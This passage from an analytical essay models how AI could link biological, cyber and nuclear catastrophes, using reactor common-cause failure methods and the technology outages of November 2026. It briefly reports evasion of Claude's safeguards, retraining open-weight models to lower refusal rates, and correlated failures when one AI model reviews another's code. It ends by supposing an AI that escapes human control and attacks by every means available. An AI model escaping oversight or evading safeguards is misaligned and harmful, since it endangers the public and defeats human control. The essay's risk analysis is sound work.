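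Several barriers remain. Launching a nuclear weapon still requires human authorisation, and warning systems can check one kind of sensor against another. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and Maas and colleagues found that they were mainly pursuing easier uses of AI, such as logistics and maintenance. However, these barriers would do little to ease a country's fear that its submarines had become detectable.

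### Is AI one cause?

A chatbot, a DNA model and a system that tracks submarines have different builders, training data and users. Teaching the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests does not change the other two. Chan and colleagues explain that safety methods for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological models. Being "AI" may therefore be too superficial a similarity to justify putting all these systems in one common-cause group.

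This objection is right about the label, but the technologies are becoming more connected because general-purpose models can now operate specialised tools. Chan and colleagues describe a language-model system that helped junior researchers carry out gene-editing experiments, and report that Claude designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. Claude also appears in the cyber cases, so the same model is now used in both fields. There is no comparable public evidence that it is involved in nuclear warning or submarine tracking.

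Reactor analysts can represent partial overlap between components. Shorthill and colleagues give an example of three components that share the same procedures, two of which also share a location. Many standard formulas treat every component in a group as interchangeable, which would hide the extra link between those two. An analyst can instead form one group of the three components that share procedures and another of the two that share a location. For AI, this means replacing the general label "AI" with specific coupling factors and checking which domains each one affects.

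#### The same model in several domains

The clearest evidence for this factor comes from misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026. As Lee describes, people used Claude to try to make one virus more transmissible and adapt another to mammals, and also used it in the attacks on about 50 organisations. Russia-based developers used it to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The biological work may have been legitimate research, although some of the researchers tried to hide its purpose. The drone project shows that a general-purpose model can help weapons developers, but the project did not involve nuclear weapons.

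#### Release or theft of model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam, an open-weight model, which means its weights are available to download. The company assessed Beam for biological, chemical and cyber risks because one release can affect all of them. Beam refused or deflected an average of 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests, but users can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less often.

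Experiments with Evo 2 show how this can happen in biology. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then trained the released model on 110 such viruses and restored some of the missing ability, though Chan and colleagues describe the result as modest. One analysis found that 61.5% of the leading biological tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The evidence for cyber is less direct, because the two attack campaigns that Lee describes relied on models that companies hosted themselves. Theft would create similar problems, though perhaps fewer people would have access to the weights if the thieves didn't share them.

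#### One provider's safeguards

A technique that bypasses all of a company's safeguards could let people use its AI for both biological and cyber attacks, while a fault in its biology filter alone would not. Anthropic was able to ban the accounts behind the cyber campaign only because they were using its own service. Military systems generally operate outside the safeguards on public chatbots, so failures of those safeguards have little direct connection to nuclear risk.

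#### Competition and the pace of progress

Competition could lead developers to shorten safety tests and states to adopt military AI before it is reliable. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 72% of respondents were at least moderately concerned about an arms race over AI in nuclear command. Competition could plausibly affect all three domains, but it is hard to show that it made a particular release or deployment less safe.

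The general pace of progress is easier to observe. Developers released almost as many biological AI tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to a count of 1,107 tools cited by Chan and colleagues. The cyber cases show similarly rapid change. AI progress may affect nuclear risk more through what states expect their rivals' systems to do than through anything those systems have done.

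The matrix below applies the nuclear method to AI for illustration. "Strong" means a documented case or a direct demonstration in that domain. "Weak" means the link is plausible but depends on expert opinion or indirect evidence, and "absent" means there is no clear direct link. The marks are judgements about the evidence, so a large risk could still be marked "weak".

| Coupling factor | Biology | Cyber | Nuclear |
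|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in several domains | Strong: attempts to use Claude in risky virus research | Strong: Claude agents used against about 50 organisations | Weak: drone software, but no nuclear case |
| Release or theft of weights | Strong: retraining restored some of Evo 2's missing ability | Weak: the main documented attacks used hosted models | Absent: no clear route except through a cyberattack |
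| One provider's safeguards | Strong: researchers tried to evade Claude's safeguards | Strong: hackers used Claude until Anthropic banned them | Absent: military systems generally sit outside them |
| Competition | Weak: could shorten testing before release | Weak: could shorten testing before release | Weak: expert concern about an arms race |
| Pace of progress | Strong: rapid growth in tools and abilities | Strong: agents now carry out much of an attack | Weak: mostly expectations about future systems |

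Biological and cyber risks are the most strongly linked, through factors that developers can partly control. Competition and the pace of progress are the main links between nuclear risk and the other two, but the evidence for these links is weaker. An analyst could therefore put biological and cyber risks in one group, and all three risks in a second group with weaker dependence. Treating the three as interchangeable would probably overstate how closely nuclear risk follows the others.

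Two strong marks in the same row mean that both domains depend on the same feature, but they don't prove that a single failure would affect both. The analyst still has to check how the feature could fail.

### Cascades between domains

Cascades need separate entries in the model, and the main ones start with a cyberattack:

- An attack on missile-warning or command systems could lead a government to believe that a nuclear strike had begun.
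- An attack on hospitals and laboratories could delay the detection of an epidemic, so that an outbreak that health officials might have contained kills more than 100,000 people.
- An attack on power or communications could weaken the response to an epidemic that had already started.

A cascade can also begin with a severe epidemic, which could leave too few staff to repair critical computer systems, or with a nuclear war, which would damage both hospitals and networks. Whatever AI contributes to the first step, the later steps depend on things such as backup systems and how quickly officials can check a warning.

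On 17 November 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, the US National Security Agency's classified internal network stopped working properly. According to *בזמן מלחמה עם איראן* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet that relays a CNN account, the fault reached a centre in Georgia that handles intelligence and cyber operations in the Middle East. Staff couldn't communicate with colleagues and switched to backup systems, which seem to have stopped the disruption from going further. There was no sign that the fault affected nuclear forces. The failure is evidence for the first part of a cascade, from a software fault to impaired intelligence during a war.

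### Where AI lowers the risk

AI also helps people prevent these catastrophes. OpenAI released a version of its GPT-5.6 model to approved security specialists in August 2026, and Lee reports that it found previously unknown flaws in the software behind Google Chrome, which Google then fixed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. AI could also detect outbreaks earlier, help inspectors check whether states are keeping to arms treaties, or give leaders better information in a crisis.

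Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may change over time. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 88% of respondents expected AI to bring significant or transformational improvements in cyber defence, yet 57% thought it would favour attackers in the near term. These views are compatible because defenders can find a flaw first and still fail to install the repair before attackers exploit it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Google report that attackers now use AI to study security patches, identify the flaws they fix and exploit unpatched systems.

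The balance looks different in biology because defenders can repair software remotely, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. In the same survey, 52% of respondents thought that AI favoured attack in biological and chemical weapons, and only 12% thought that defence was keeping pace.

The same progress in AI could raise biological risk while lowering cyber risk. Suppose two levels of AI capability are equally likely next year. At the higher level, the chance of a biological catastrophe is 2% and the chance of a cyber one is 1%. At the lower level, the figures are reversed. Each catastrophe then has an overall probability of 1.5%. If they are independent once the level is known, the chance of both is 0.02%, slightly below the 0.0225% found by multiplying their overall probabilities. If both risks were instead 2% at the higher level and 1% at the lower, the chance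 of both catastrophes would be 0.025%. A shared cause can thus make two catastrophes more or less likely to coincide, depending on whether it moves their risks in the same direction.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures between 12 and 17 November 2026 provides a small test of these distinctions. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine, affecting Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA, Apple and Marriott. The FAA fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. People suspected a common cause, and many suspected AI.

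The known causes were mostly different. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix from July. The FAA's network became overloaded, possibly after a contractor installed a new router in Arkansas. Workday's disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote data to the live databases. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. United, Marriott and Anthropic gave little or no public explanation.

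Microsoft's outage was a common-cause failure inside one company. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) explains that the defect lay dormant until a problem with Teams coincided with a 14% cut in the capacity of the gateway servers. The failure then spread to more than 80% of the affected gateways. The defect those servers shared had no known connection to the router in Arkansas.

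Only the NSA outage had a reported link to AI. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart properly after organisations patched those flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources gave the same explanation. Without that patch, the NSA's network might have stayed up, but planes would still have been grounded and Microsoft's email would have failed.

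Some politicians nevertheless thought the outages were connected. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) quotes Representative James Walkinshaw as saying that the outages were "not coincidences" and that everyone was "frantically patching systems". Senator Mark Warner argued that AI was finding flaws so fast that organisations had to change too many systems at once. Clayton told Congress that the incidents were unrelated but agreed that the rate of patching was increasing.

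If Warner's explanation is right, the rush to patch is a gradual shared cause, and outages should become more common over months or years. But Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that American and British data from Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, show outages falling since about 2022, once the pandemic years are set aside. That counts against a long-term effect from AI, although the rush to fix PHP had begun only weeks earlier and might not yet show up in the trend.

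Downdetector's data also provide a rough base rate. The site normally records slightly more than one large outage a week, defined as over 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, and that week it recorded four. If such outages were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.1 a week, a week with at least four would happen by chance about once a year. Two other weeks in the previous year had even more. Three such weeks is more than this simple calculation predicts, but too few to establish a common cause, and one of them was Christmas week.

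The attention may also have made the cluster look larger. After Microsoft's email and the country's flights had failed, reporters had a reason to cover smaller faults. A sign-in problem at Marriott would probably have received much less coverage a month earlier. But Downdetector flagged problems at 67 American services on 17 November, compared with 16 on a typical day, so news coverage can't explain the whole pattern.

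Nobody has the job of investigating all these failures together. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board has had no members since January 2025, so the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves. A shared supplier or software component might not look important in any one organisation's account.

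The public evidence therefore supports one indirect link to AI and doesn't rule out a wider effect from faster patching, but it doesn't support treating the nine outages as one AI-caused event. The NSA case also exposes a gap in the running example, which counts only cyberattacks. If organisations rushed to fix a flaw that AI had found and a faulty patch did $100 billion of damage, the model would not count this as a cyber catastrophe.

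## What correlation changes and what it leaves unchanged

AI could raise the marginal probability of each catastrophe, which is a level effect. It could also make the catastrophes more likely to happen in the same year through a dependence effect, which changes how often they coincide but not their marginal probabilities.

A level effect is easy to confuse with correlation because it also makes coincidences more common. If two events each become three times as likely but remain independent, the chance of both rises ninefold.

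### The running example

The running example has two AI conditions, ordinary and severe, which are equally likely to hold in the coming year. In the severe condition, AI systems are more capable, more people can use them, and their safeguards are weaker.

| Annual probability | Ordinary | Severe | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Cyber | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Nuclear | 0.5% | 1% | 0.75% |
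| Sum | 1.8% | 7.5% | 4.65% |

The biological figures, 0.3% and 1.5%, come from the discussion of double counting. The cyber and nuclear figures are invented, as is the assumption that the two conditions are equally likely. Each marginal probability is the average of the two figures in its row.

To find the chance of at least one catastrophe if the three are independent, multiply the chances that each does not happen and subtract the result from 1:

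1 − (0.991 × 0.97 × 0.9925) ≈ 4.59%

This is slightly less than the sum, 4.65%, because a few years contain more than one catastrophe. The chance of all three is 0.009 × 0.03 × 0.0075, or about 0.0002% (one in 490,000).

If the world were certain to stay in the ordinary condition, the chance of all three catastrophes would be about one in 6.7 million. The possibility of the severe condition makes biological and cyber catastrophes three times as likely and nuclear ones 1.5 times as likely, which raises the chance of all three by a factor of 13.5. This increase is entirely a level effect, because the calculation treats the catastrophes as independent.

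### Why the expected number stays the same

Out of 100,000 possible versions of next year, on average 900 contain a biological catastrophe, 3,000 a cyber catastrophe and 750 a nuclear one, for a total of 4,650 catastrophes. Dependence changes how often these catastrophes occur in the same year. If a biological catastrophe is moved from a year with no other catastrophe to one that already has a cyber catastrophe, the total is still 4,650. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore 0.0465 a year, whatever the dependence.

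Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show the same thing with two people, one with a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the other with a 1 in 4 chance:

- If the risks are independent, both people die with probability 1/8 and neither dies with probability 3/8.
- If the second person dies only when the first does, both die with probability 1/4 and neither with probability 1/2.
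- If they never die together, neither survives less often than before: the chance that both live falls to 1/4.

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in each case. With the individual risks fixed, a higher correlation makes both the worst outcome and the outcome where nobody dies more likely.

Similarly, the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses, whether or not the losses are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the conditions for this: no loss is negative, all the losses use the same units and period, their expected values are finite, and no loss is counted twice.

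They also warn against adding up loss estimates from studies that each consider one domain in isolation. If a cyberattack would make an epidemic deadlier by disabling hospitals, an estimate of epidemic losses that assumes working hospitals is too low, and adding it to the cyber losses gives the wrong total.

### All must fail, or any one is enough

Shared causes made the two-pump plant a hundred times more likely to lose its cooling, but we should not expect them to raise the chance of a catastrophe by the same factor.

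The plant loses cooling only if both pumps fail, whereas any one of the three catastrophes is enough to make a terrible year. Fault-tree analysts express this difference through minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event at the top of the tree. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes finding these sets as a main task in solving a tree. Loss of cooling has one minimal cut set, containing both pump failures, while "at least one catastrophe" has three, each containing a single event.

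*Sensitivity Study on the Correlation Level of Seismic Failures* (2021), which examines earthquake risk at Korean reactors, explains that full correlation gives an AND gate in a fault tree its highest probability and an OR gate its lowest. Assuming full correlation is therefore cautious when estimating the chance that two reactors are both damaged, but it understates the chance that at least one is.

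*A simple case study of multi-unit seismic PSA for seismic dependency* (Lim, 2018) gives figures for a site with two reactors. In one range of fairly strong earthquakes, when failures were independent, about 4.1 accidents per million years damaged at least one reactor and 0.24 per million years damaged both. When failures were totally dependent, there were 2.1 accidents per million years, and all of them damaged both reactors.

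The dependence in a full-scale assessment is less extreme. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, estimate that each reactor at an American two-reactor site has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of core damage a year. The chance of damage to both is about 1 in 77,000. If the reactors were independent, the chance of both in one year would be about 1 in 64 million, so dependence makes a double accident more than 800 times as likely. It lowers the chance of at least one accident by only about 5%. (The true dependence may be weaker, since Cooper and Kuritzky had little data on failures that cross between reactors and chose cautious values.)

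When events are rare, the chance that two or more occur together is often so small that correlation can raise it several hundredfold while only slightly reducing the chance of at least one event.

### How far dependence can move the answer

The marginal probabilities alone set limits on what any dependence could do. The 100,000 imagined years are again the easiest way to find them.

The number of years with at least one catastrophe is lowest if every biological and nuclear catastrophe falls in a year that also has a cyber one. It is then 3,000 (3%), and it can't be lower because that many years have a cyber catastrophe. The number is highest, at 4,650 (4.65%), if no two catastrophes share a year. Between 0 and 750 years (0.75%) can have all three, since only 750 have a nuclear catastrophe.

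These are examples of the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) extends them to the chance that at least a given number of events occur. At least two catastrophes can occur in at most 1,650 years, or 1.65%, because every such year includes a biological or nuclear catastrophe and there are only 1,650 of those. Halving the total of 4,650 catastrophes gives a looser limit of 2,325 years.

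| Result in one year | Independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.0465 | 0.0465 | 0.0465 |
| At least one | 4.59% | 3% | 4.65% |
| At least two | 0.056% | 0% | 1.65% |
| All three | 0.0002% | 0% | 0.75% |

The highest figures can't all hold at once. For example, if all three catastrophes coincided in 0.75% of years, two or more would coincide in at most 0.9% of years.

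The limits use only the marginals, so extra information can narrow the limits. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that limits of the same form hold for conditional probabilities. The chance of all three catastrophes can't exceed the 0.3% chance of a biological one in the ordinary condition, or the 1% chance of a nuclear one in the severe condition. An analyst who trusts those figures can therefore lower the overall upper limit from 0.75% to their average, 0.65%.

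The chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 4.65% only if the catastrophes were mutually exclusive. That is conceivable if, say, a cyber catastrophe early in the year led governments to restrict AI before anyone used it to start an epidemic. If AI only makes the catastrophes more likely to coincide, the chance of at least one lies between 3% and 4.59%. Positive dependence could lower that chance by about a third at most, but could raise the chance of all three by a factor of about 3,700. With these inputs, a shared AI condition creates only weak dependence, while a shared shock could create much stronger dependence.

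For earthquakes, Lim suggests using the independent figure for at least one damaged reactor and the fully dependent figure for both, as a cautious shortcut. The equivalent here would be 4.59% for at least one catastrophe and 0.75% for all three. No single set of circumstances could produce both numbers, so an analyst shouldn't combine them in one estimate of loss. But each is a reasonable upper bound on its own if negative dependence seems unlikely. A review by Sandia National Laboratories covers other ways to set bounds when information about dependence is incomplete.

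A correlation coefficient is a poor alternative to ask experts for, because its familiar scale from −1 to 1 is misleading for rare events. A formula in Bernard and colleagues implies that the correlation between cyber and nuclear catastrophes in the running example can't exceed 0.49, because the cyber ones are four times as common and most must happen without a nuclear one. An expert who answered "0.7" would be describing something impossible. Even a correlation of 0.1, which sounds negligible, would raise the chance of both from 0.0225% to about 0.17%, more than seven times as high. Correct figures for every pair of catastrophes would still not determine how often all three coincide.

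### Safeguards and the capacity to respond

The reactor lesson does apply to the safeguards against each catastrophe because, like the pumps, they must all fail for the catastrophe to happen. For example, an attacker who wants to start an epidemic might have to get past an AI model's refusals and a DNA supplier's screening, and health officials would then have to fail to contain the outbreak.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 0.1, and nine of the techniques add no protection. The paper concludes that a technique is especially valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the rest. Adding a mediocre safeguard of a new kind may therefore reduce risk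 more than adding an excellent one that fails in the same circumstances as an existing safeguard.

The number of safeguards is a poor measure of how different they are. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that checks can fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to write code and another to review it nominally has two checks, but both copies may overlook the same flaw.

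When safeguards tend to fail together, the catastrophe they are meant to prevent becomes more likely, so correlation at one level of a model can raise the marginal probabilities at the next. The earlier result that positive correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe therefore holds only if the marginal probabilities stay fixed.

The Korean earthquake study found this complication. Its full model included correlation both among the redundant parts inside each reactor and between the two reactors. As correlation increased, so did the overall frequency of accidents that damaged at least one reactor. Redundant parts inside each reactor became more likely to fail together, which raised the frequency by more than the greater overlap between accidents at the two reactors lowered it. For ground accelerations above 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity, more correlation lowered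 the frequency instead, probably because shaking this strong breaks most of the redundant parts anyway, so correlation inside a reactor adds less.

The theft of a model's weights could similarly raise the marginal probabilities of biological and cyber catastrophes and make the two more likely to coincide. An analyst who kept the marginals fixed and modelled only the coincidence might conclude that the theft had made a year without catastrophe more likely.

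Response capacity is also a form of redundancy. A region with overwhelmed hospitals can send patients elsewhere, and a company with too few engineers can borrow some, as long as other regions and companies don't need that capacity at the same time. Backups may also share a weakness. Emergency teams in ten cities are much less useful if they all depend on one communications network and it is down.

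### When losses more than add

Coincidence raises the expected loss if one catastrophe weakens the response to another. Suppose a biological or a cyber catastrophe alone does 100 units of harm, but the two together do 300, because hospitals lose their computers when they most need them. The expected loss from these two catastrophes is then:

0.9 + 3 + (100 × the chance of both)

If biological and cyber catastrophes are independent, the chance of both is 0.027%, and the last term, the extra loss when both happen, adds 0.027 units to 3.9, less than 1%. If every biological catastrophe coincided with a cyber one, the chance of both would be 0.9%, and the extra loss would add 0.9 units, or 23%.

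The size of the extra loss matters as much as the dependence. If the combination caused a lasting collapse that did 10,000 extra units of harm, the extra term would be 2.7 units even under independence, adding about 69% to the original 3.9. People who worry mainly about civilisation failing to recover therefore have more reason to care about catastrophes coinciding than people who worry about the average year's damage. They also need evidence that the combination would be so much worse than its parts.

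Two catastrophes together sometimes cause less loss than the sum of what each would cause alone. Wiener (2020) notes in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that the joint effects of several hazards can reinforce or offset one another. A nuclear war might destroy networks that a cyberattack had already disabled, so adding the two losses would count those networks twice. Travel restrictions during an epidemic could leave fewer people in the cities when a bomb went off. Whether the extra term is positive depends on the pair of catastrophes and their order.

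Correlation can also raise the expected loss from a single catastrophe if analysts calculate that loss by multiplying uncertain factors, as in the rule that risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Suppose threat and vulnerability are each equally likely to score 1 or 3, so both average 2. Their product averages 4 if they vary independently, but 5 if they are always high or low together, because it is then 1 half the time and 9 the other half.

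*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models such a case for harm from AI agents in finance, where an attacker can push all the factors up at once. The expected loss is 2.1 times what an analyst would get by multiplying the factors' averages. The extreme losses are worse still, with one episode in 1,000 causing more than 210 times the expected loss. Attackers trigger only 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. Expected losses still add across catastrophes, but the analyst has to include the correlations within each catastrophe when calculating its expected loss.

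Even if catastrophes cause no extra harm by coinciding, some people would rather they happened separately. Bernard and colleagues call this catastrophe aversion, a preference for having a given expected number of deaths spread across many small events rather than concentrated in a few large ones. They note that it isn't obvious a society should have this preference. One could argue that each death matters equally however many others occur that day, or that a society loses something more when a whole community dies. A catastrophe-averse government would pay to make catastrophes less likely to coincide even if the expected loss stayed the same. It should keep this preference separate from its estimate of the extra harm from coincidence. If it raises that estimate because large disasters seem especially terrible, and then also applies catastrophe aversion, it counts the same concern twice.

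## Common-cause formulas from nuclear engineering and how far they transfer

The marginal probabilities in the running example are consistent with any chance from 0 to 0.75% of all three catastrophes happening in one year. Reactor analysts have the same problem when they know how often one pump fails but not how often three fail together. They use parametric models, short formulas that divide a component's failure probability into a part for failing alone and parts for failing together with others. The same arithmetic works for catastrophes, but the formulas need parameter values, which for pumps come from decades of records.

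### Four formulas for three pumps

Suppose a reactor has three identical pumps, any one of which can cool it. Let Qₜ be the total probability that a given pump fails when needed. Q₁ is the probability that it fails for reasons of its own, Q₂ the probability that a shared cause stops one particular pair, and Q₃ the probability that a shared cause stops all three. Each pump belongs to two pairs, so:

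Qₜ = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

The plant loses its cooling if the pumps fail separately, if a shared cause stops two and the third fails by itself, or if one cause stops them all:

P(no cooling) = Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₃

Fleming's beta-factor model is the simplest way to assign values to these terms. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a pump's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause always stops the whole group, so Q₂ is zero.

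The multiple Greek letter model allows for causes that stop only some of the pumps. Here β is the chance that a pump's failure extends to at least one other pump, and γ is the chance that a failure shared by two pumps also reaches the third. Larger groups of pumps need more parameters.

The alpha-factor model counts events instead of failed pumps. α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the fractions of all failure events in which exactly one, two or three pumps fail, so they add up to 1. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, explains that the NRC uses this model because analysts can calculate the fractions directly from event records. If the plant tests all its pumps at the same time, which engineers call non-staggered testing, the formula is:

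Qₖ = [k ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ ÷ αₜ) × Qₜ

Here m is the number of components in the group and k is the number that fail. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other components that fail along with a given one. αₜ is the average number of components that fail per event, which for three pumps is α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃.

Suppose α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02. In 100 failure events, 95 stop one pump, three stop two pumps and two stop all three. That makes 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures. So when a given pump fails, the chance that all three have failed is about 5.6% (6 ÷ 107), even though only 2% of events stop all three. If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the plant loses its cooling about once in 18,000 demands.

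In the multiple Greek letter model, the same pumps have a β of 11.2% and a γ of 50%. In the beta-factor model with that β, every shared failure stops all three pumps, so the calculated probability of losing cooling is twice the correct value.

The binomial failure rate model starts from shocks. *Estimators for the binomial failure rate common cause model* attributes the original version to Vesely: random shocks hit the system, and each component has the same chance, p, of failing in a shock. Later versions add a lethal shock, which stops everything. PTC's *Binomial Failure Rate Model*, a page from a software manual, gives the total failure probability of one component. If I is the probability that it fails independently, S the probability of a non-lethal shock and L the probability of a lethal one, then:

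Qₜ = I + pS + L

With I = 0.0009, S = 0.0002, p = 0.4 and L = 0.00002, each pump again fails once in 1,000 demands. All three fail together with probability p³S + L, or about 3.3 in 100,000. About 22% of the non-lethal shocks stop no pumps. These shocks don't appear in the failure records, so analysts have to infer how many there were.

| Model | A particular pair fails together (Q₂) | All three fail together (Q₃) |
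|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 0 | βQₜ |
| Multiple Greek letter | ½β(1 − γ)Qₜ | βγQₜ |
| Alpha factor, non-staggered | (α₂ ÷ αₜ)Qₜ | 3(α₃ ÷ αₜ)Qₜ |
| Binomial failure rate | p²(1 − p)S | p³S + L |

### How the testing schedule changes the answer

Many plants stagger their tests, checking one pump at a time and testing the others only if that one fails. Each round then gives three chances, instead of one, to find a fault in all three pumps. Shared failures therefore make up a larger part of the record, and the formula has to correct for this. For staggered testing, Q₃ is α₃Qₜ. With the same three alpha factors, failures of all three pumps together account for 2% of a pump's failure probability, rather than 5.6%.

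The choice matters in practice because the event records don't include the schedule each plant used. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, calculated the chance that two emergency diesel generators would both fail while running. With the same recorded failures, the result ranged from 6.7 to 18.6 in a million depending on the schedule assumed.

### Estimating the parameters from event records

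The alpha factors for American reactors come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how analysts build it from the failure reports that plants submit. Two analysts review each event, a third checks it for consistency, and outside experts do a final review. The analysts still have to use engineering judgement, because reports are often unclear about how badly a component had deteriorated or whether two failures had the same cause.

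For each event, the analysts write an impact vector, which gives a weight to each possible number of failed components. They also have to convert events from plants with different numbers of components. In 2014, for example, a manufacturing fault stopped two of one plant's three diesel generators. If two of those three were picked at random, the chance of picking both failed ones would be one in three, and any other pick would include exactly one. For a plant with two generators, the event therefore counts as a third of a double failure and two-thirds of a single one.

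Analysts can also count damage that fell short of failure. In 2008, poor maintenance stopped one of a plant's five generators, and analysts treated each of the other four as 10% failed. For a plant with two generators, that event counts as 0.046 of a double failure.

A third event, in 2012, stopped both generators at a plant that had two. The three events add up to 1.38 double failures, against about 179 single ones, which makes α₂ about 0.8% for generators that fail while running. Analysts then combine this figure with a prior, a starting estimate based on many kinds of equipment, which raises it to 0.9%. Generators are among the most closely watched machines in a nuclear plant, yet the 2006–2020 records contain only three shared failures while running, and analysts had to decide how much two of them should count. Another three events involved generators that failed to start or to take up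 their load, which analysts treat separately.

The data are also getting sparser. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that the database has 164 common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about three. Plants have presumably become safer, but the parameters are becoming harder to estimate. As the rate fell, analysts also stopped using older records because they no longer described current plants. Estimates published in 2003 used data from 1985 onward, while those published since 2009 have used none from before 1997.

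### The move toward causes

An ordinary alpha factor combines every kind of cause. If inspectors trace one pump's failure to a specific fault, such as poor maintenance, and use the factor to estimate how likely that fault was to disable the other pumps too, the plant's owner can reasonably object that the figure also includes floods and design errors.

The causal alpha-factor method calculates a separate set of ratios for each cause:

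αₖ,ᵢ = (events from cause i that stop k components) ÷ (all failure events from cause i)

There are five groups of causes: faults inside the component, design, environment, human error and everything else. Ma and colleagues found that, across all equipment, the starting estimates were two to three times the general figure for environmental causes and about half of it for faults inside the component.

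However, the NRC handbook generally advises analysts not to use the causal ratios when they assess a fault at a plant, except to test how sensitive a result is. It instead recommends ratios that combine all causes for a particular type of equipment, such as pumps or valves. One reason is that a rare design fault might disable a whole group of components almost every time it occurs. If that fault has seldom appeared in the records, the ratio for design faults will mostly reflect others that are less likely to disable the whole group.

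Industry engineers Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) raise further problems in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*. The database has room for only one cause per failure, even when several contributed. In an NRC example they repeat, maintenance staff leave a pump's control cabinet unsealed, a pipe leaks steam into the room, and the pump fails because of the humidity. The recorded cause would usually be the humidity. Dividing a small record among five causes also leaves few events for each. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that a high estimate is more than 20 times the middle one, and about 5% have an error factor above 10,000. They would remove every estimate with an error factor above 20 and, where analysts still need a figure, use another method, such as asking experts.

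Wishart and colleagues would also stop using common-cause formulas for extreme environmental events, such as a mass of debris that blocks a plant's water intakes. When such an event makes equipment fail, it stops both of two similar components about 22% of the time, compared with about 2% for failures in general. They want analysts to model the debris as a separate event and work out which equipment it would disable. Ma and colleagues recommend the same approach for a digital control system that operates several other systems, because analysts can trace the effects of its failure.

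AI is more like the control system than like the unidentified causes that a beta factor is meant to cover. An analyst who suspects AI and can describe how it affects each domain should include it in the model as a separate cause. A general dependence parameter would then cover only the remaining causes.

### Badly drawn groups

Analysts can overstate common-cause risk by putting the wrong components in a group, as the overlapping generator groups showed, or by applying one reactor's dependence parameters to the links between reactors. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021 and found only ten that had affected similar components in more than one reactor. It now tells analysts to multiply the dependence parameters between reactors by 0.1 until it has better estimates. For one plant with four generators, this reduced the estimated chance that a shared cause would stop all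 four from 46 to 4.6 in a million.

The standard formulas also require every component in a group to have the same failure probability, which is why the NRC generally leaves a spare generator of a different design out of the group. The three catastrophes don't meet this requirement. In the running example, a cyber catastrophe is four times as likely as a nuclear one, and the two have almost nothing in common physically.

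Different kinds of machine can still fail together if they share a part. In 1998 the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed on both an electric pump and a steam-driven one at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. Some NRC models therefore include a shared failure for both kinds of pump, which reduces the benefit of having two kinds. The handbook now advises analysts to leave this term out and mention the possibility as an uncertainty instead, because the data are so limited that the term would add more uncertainty than it is worth. A general-purpose AI model that both biological and cyber attackers use is a similar shared part. The evidence that both use it is much better than the evidence on how often it would cause both catastrophes.

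### A shared shock in the running example

Suppose the chance of a lethal shock, one that causes all three catastrophes, is 0.075% each year, or about one in 1,300. This figure is invented for illustration. The shock might be an AI system that escapes human control and attacks by every means available, or a world war in which AI helps the combatants use every weapon they have.

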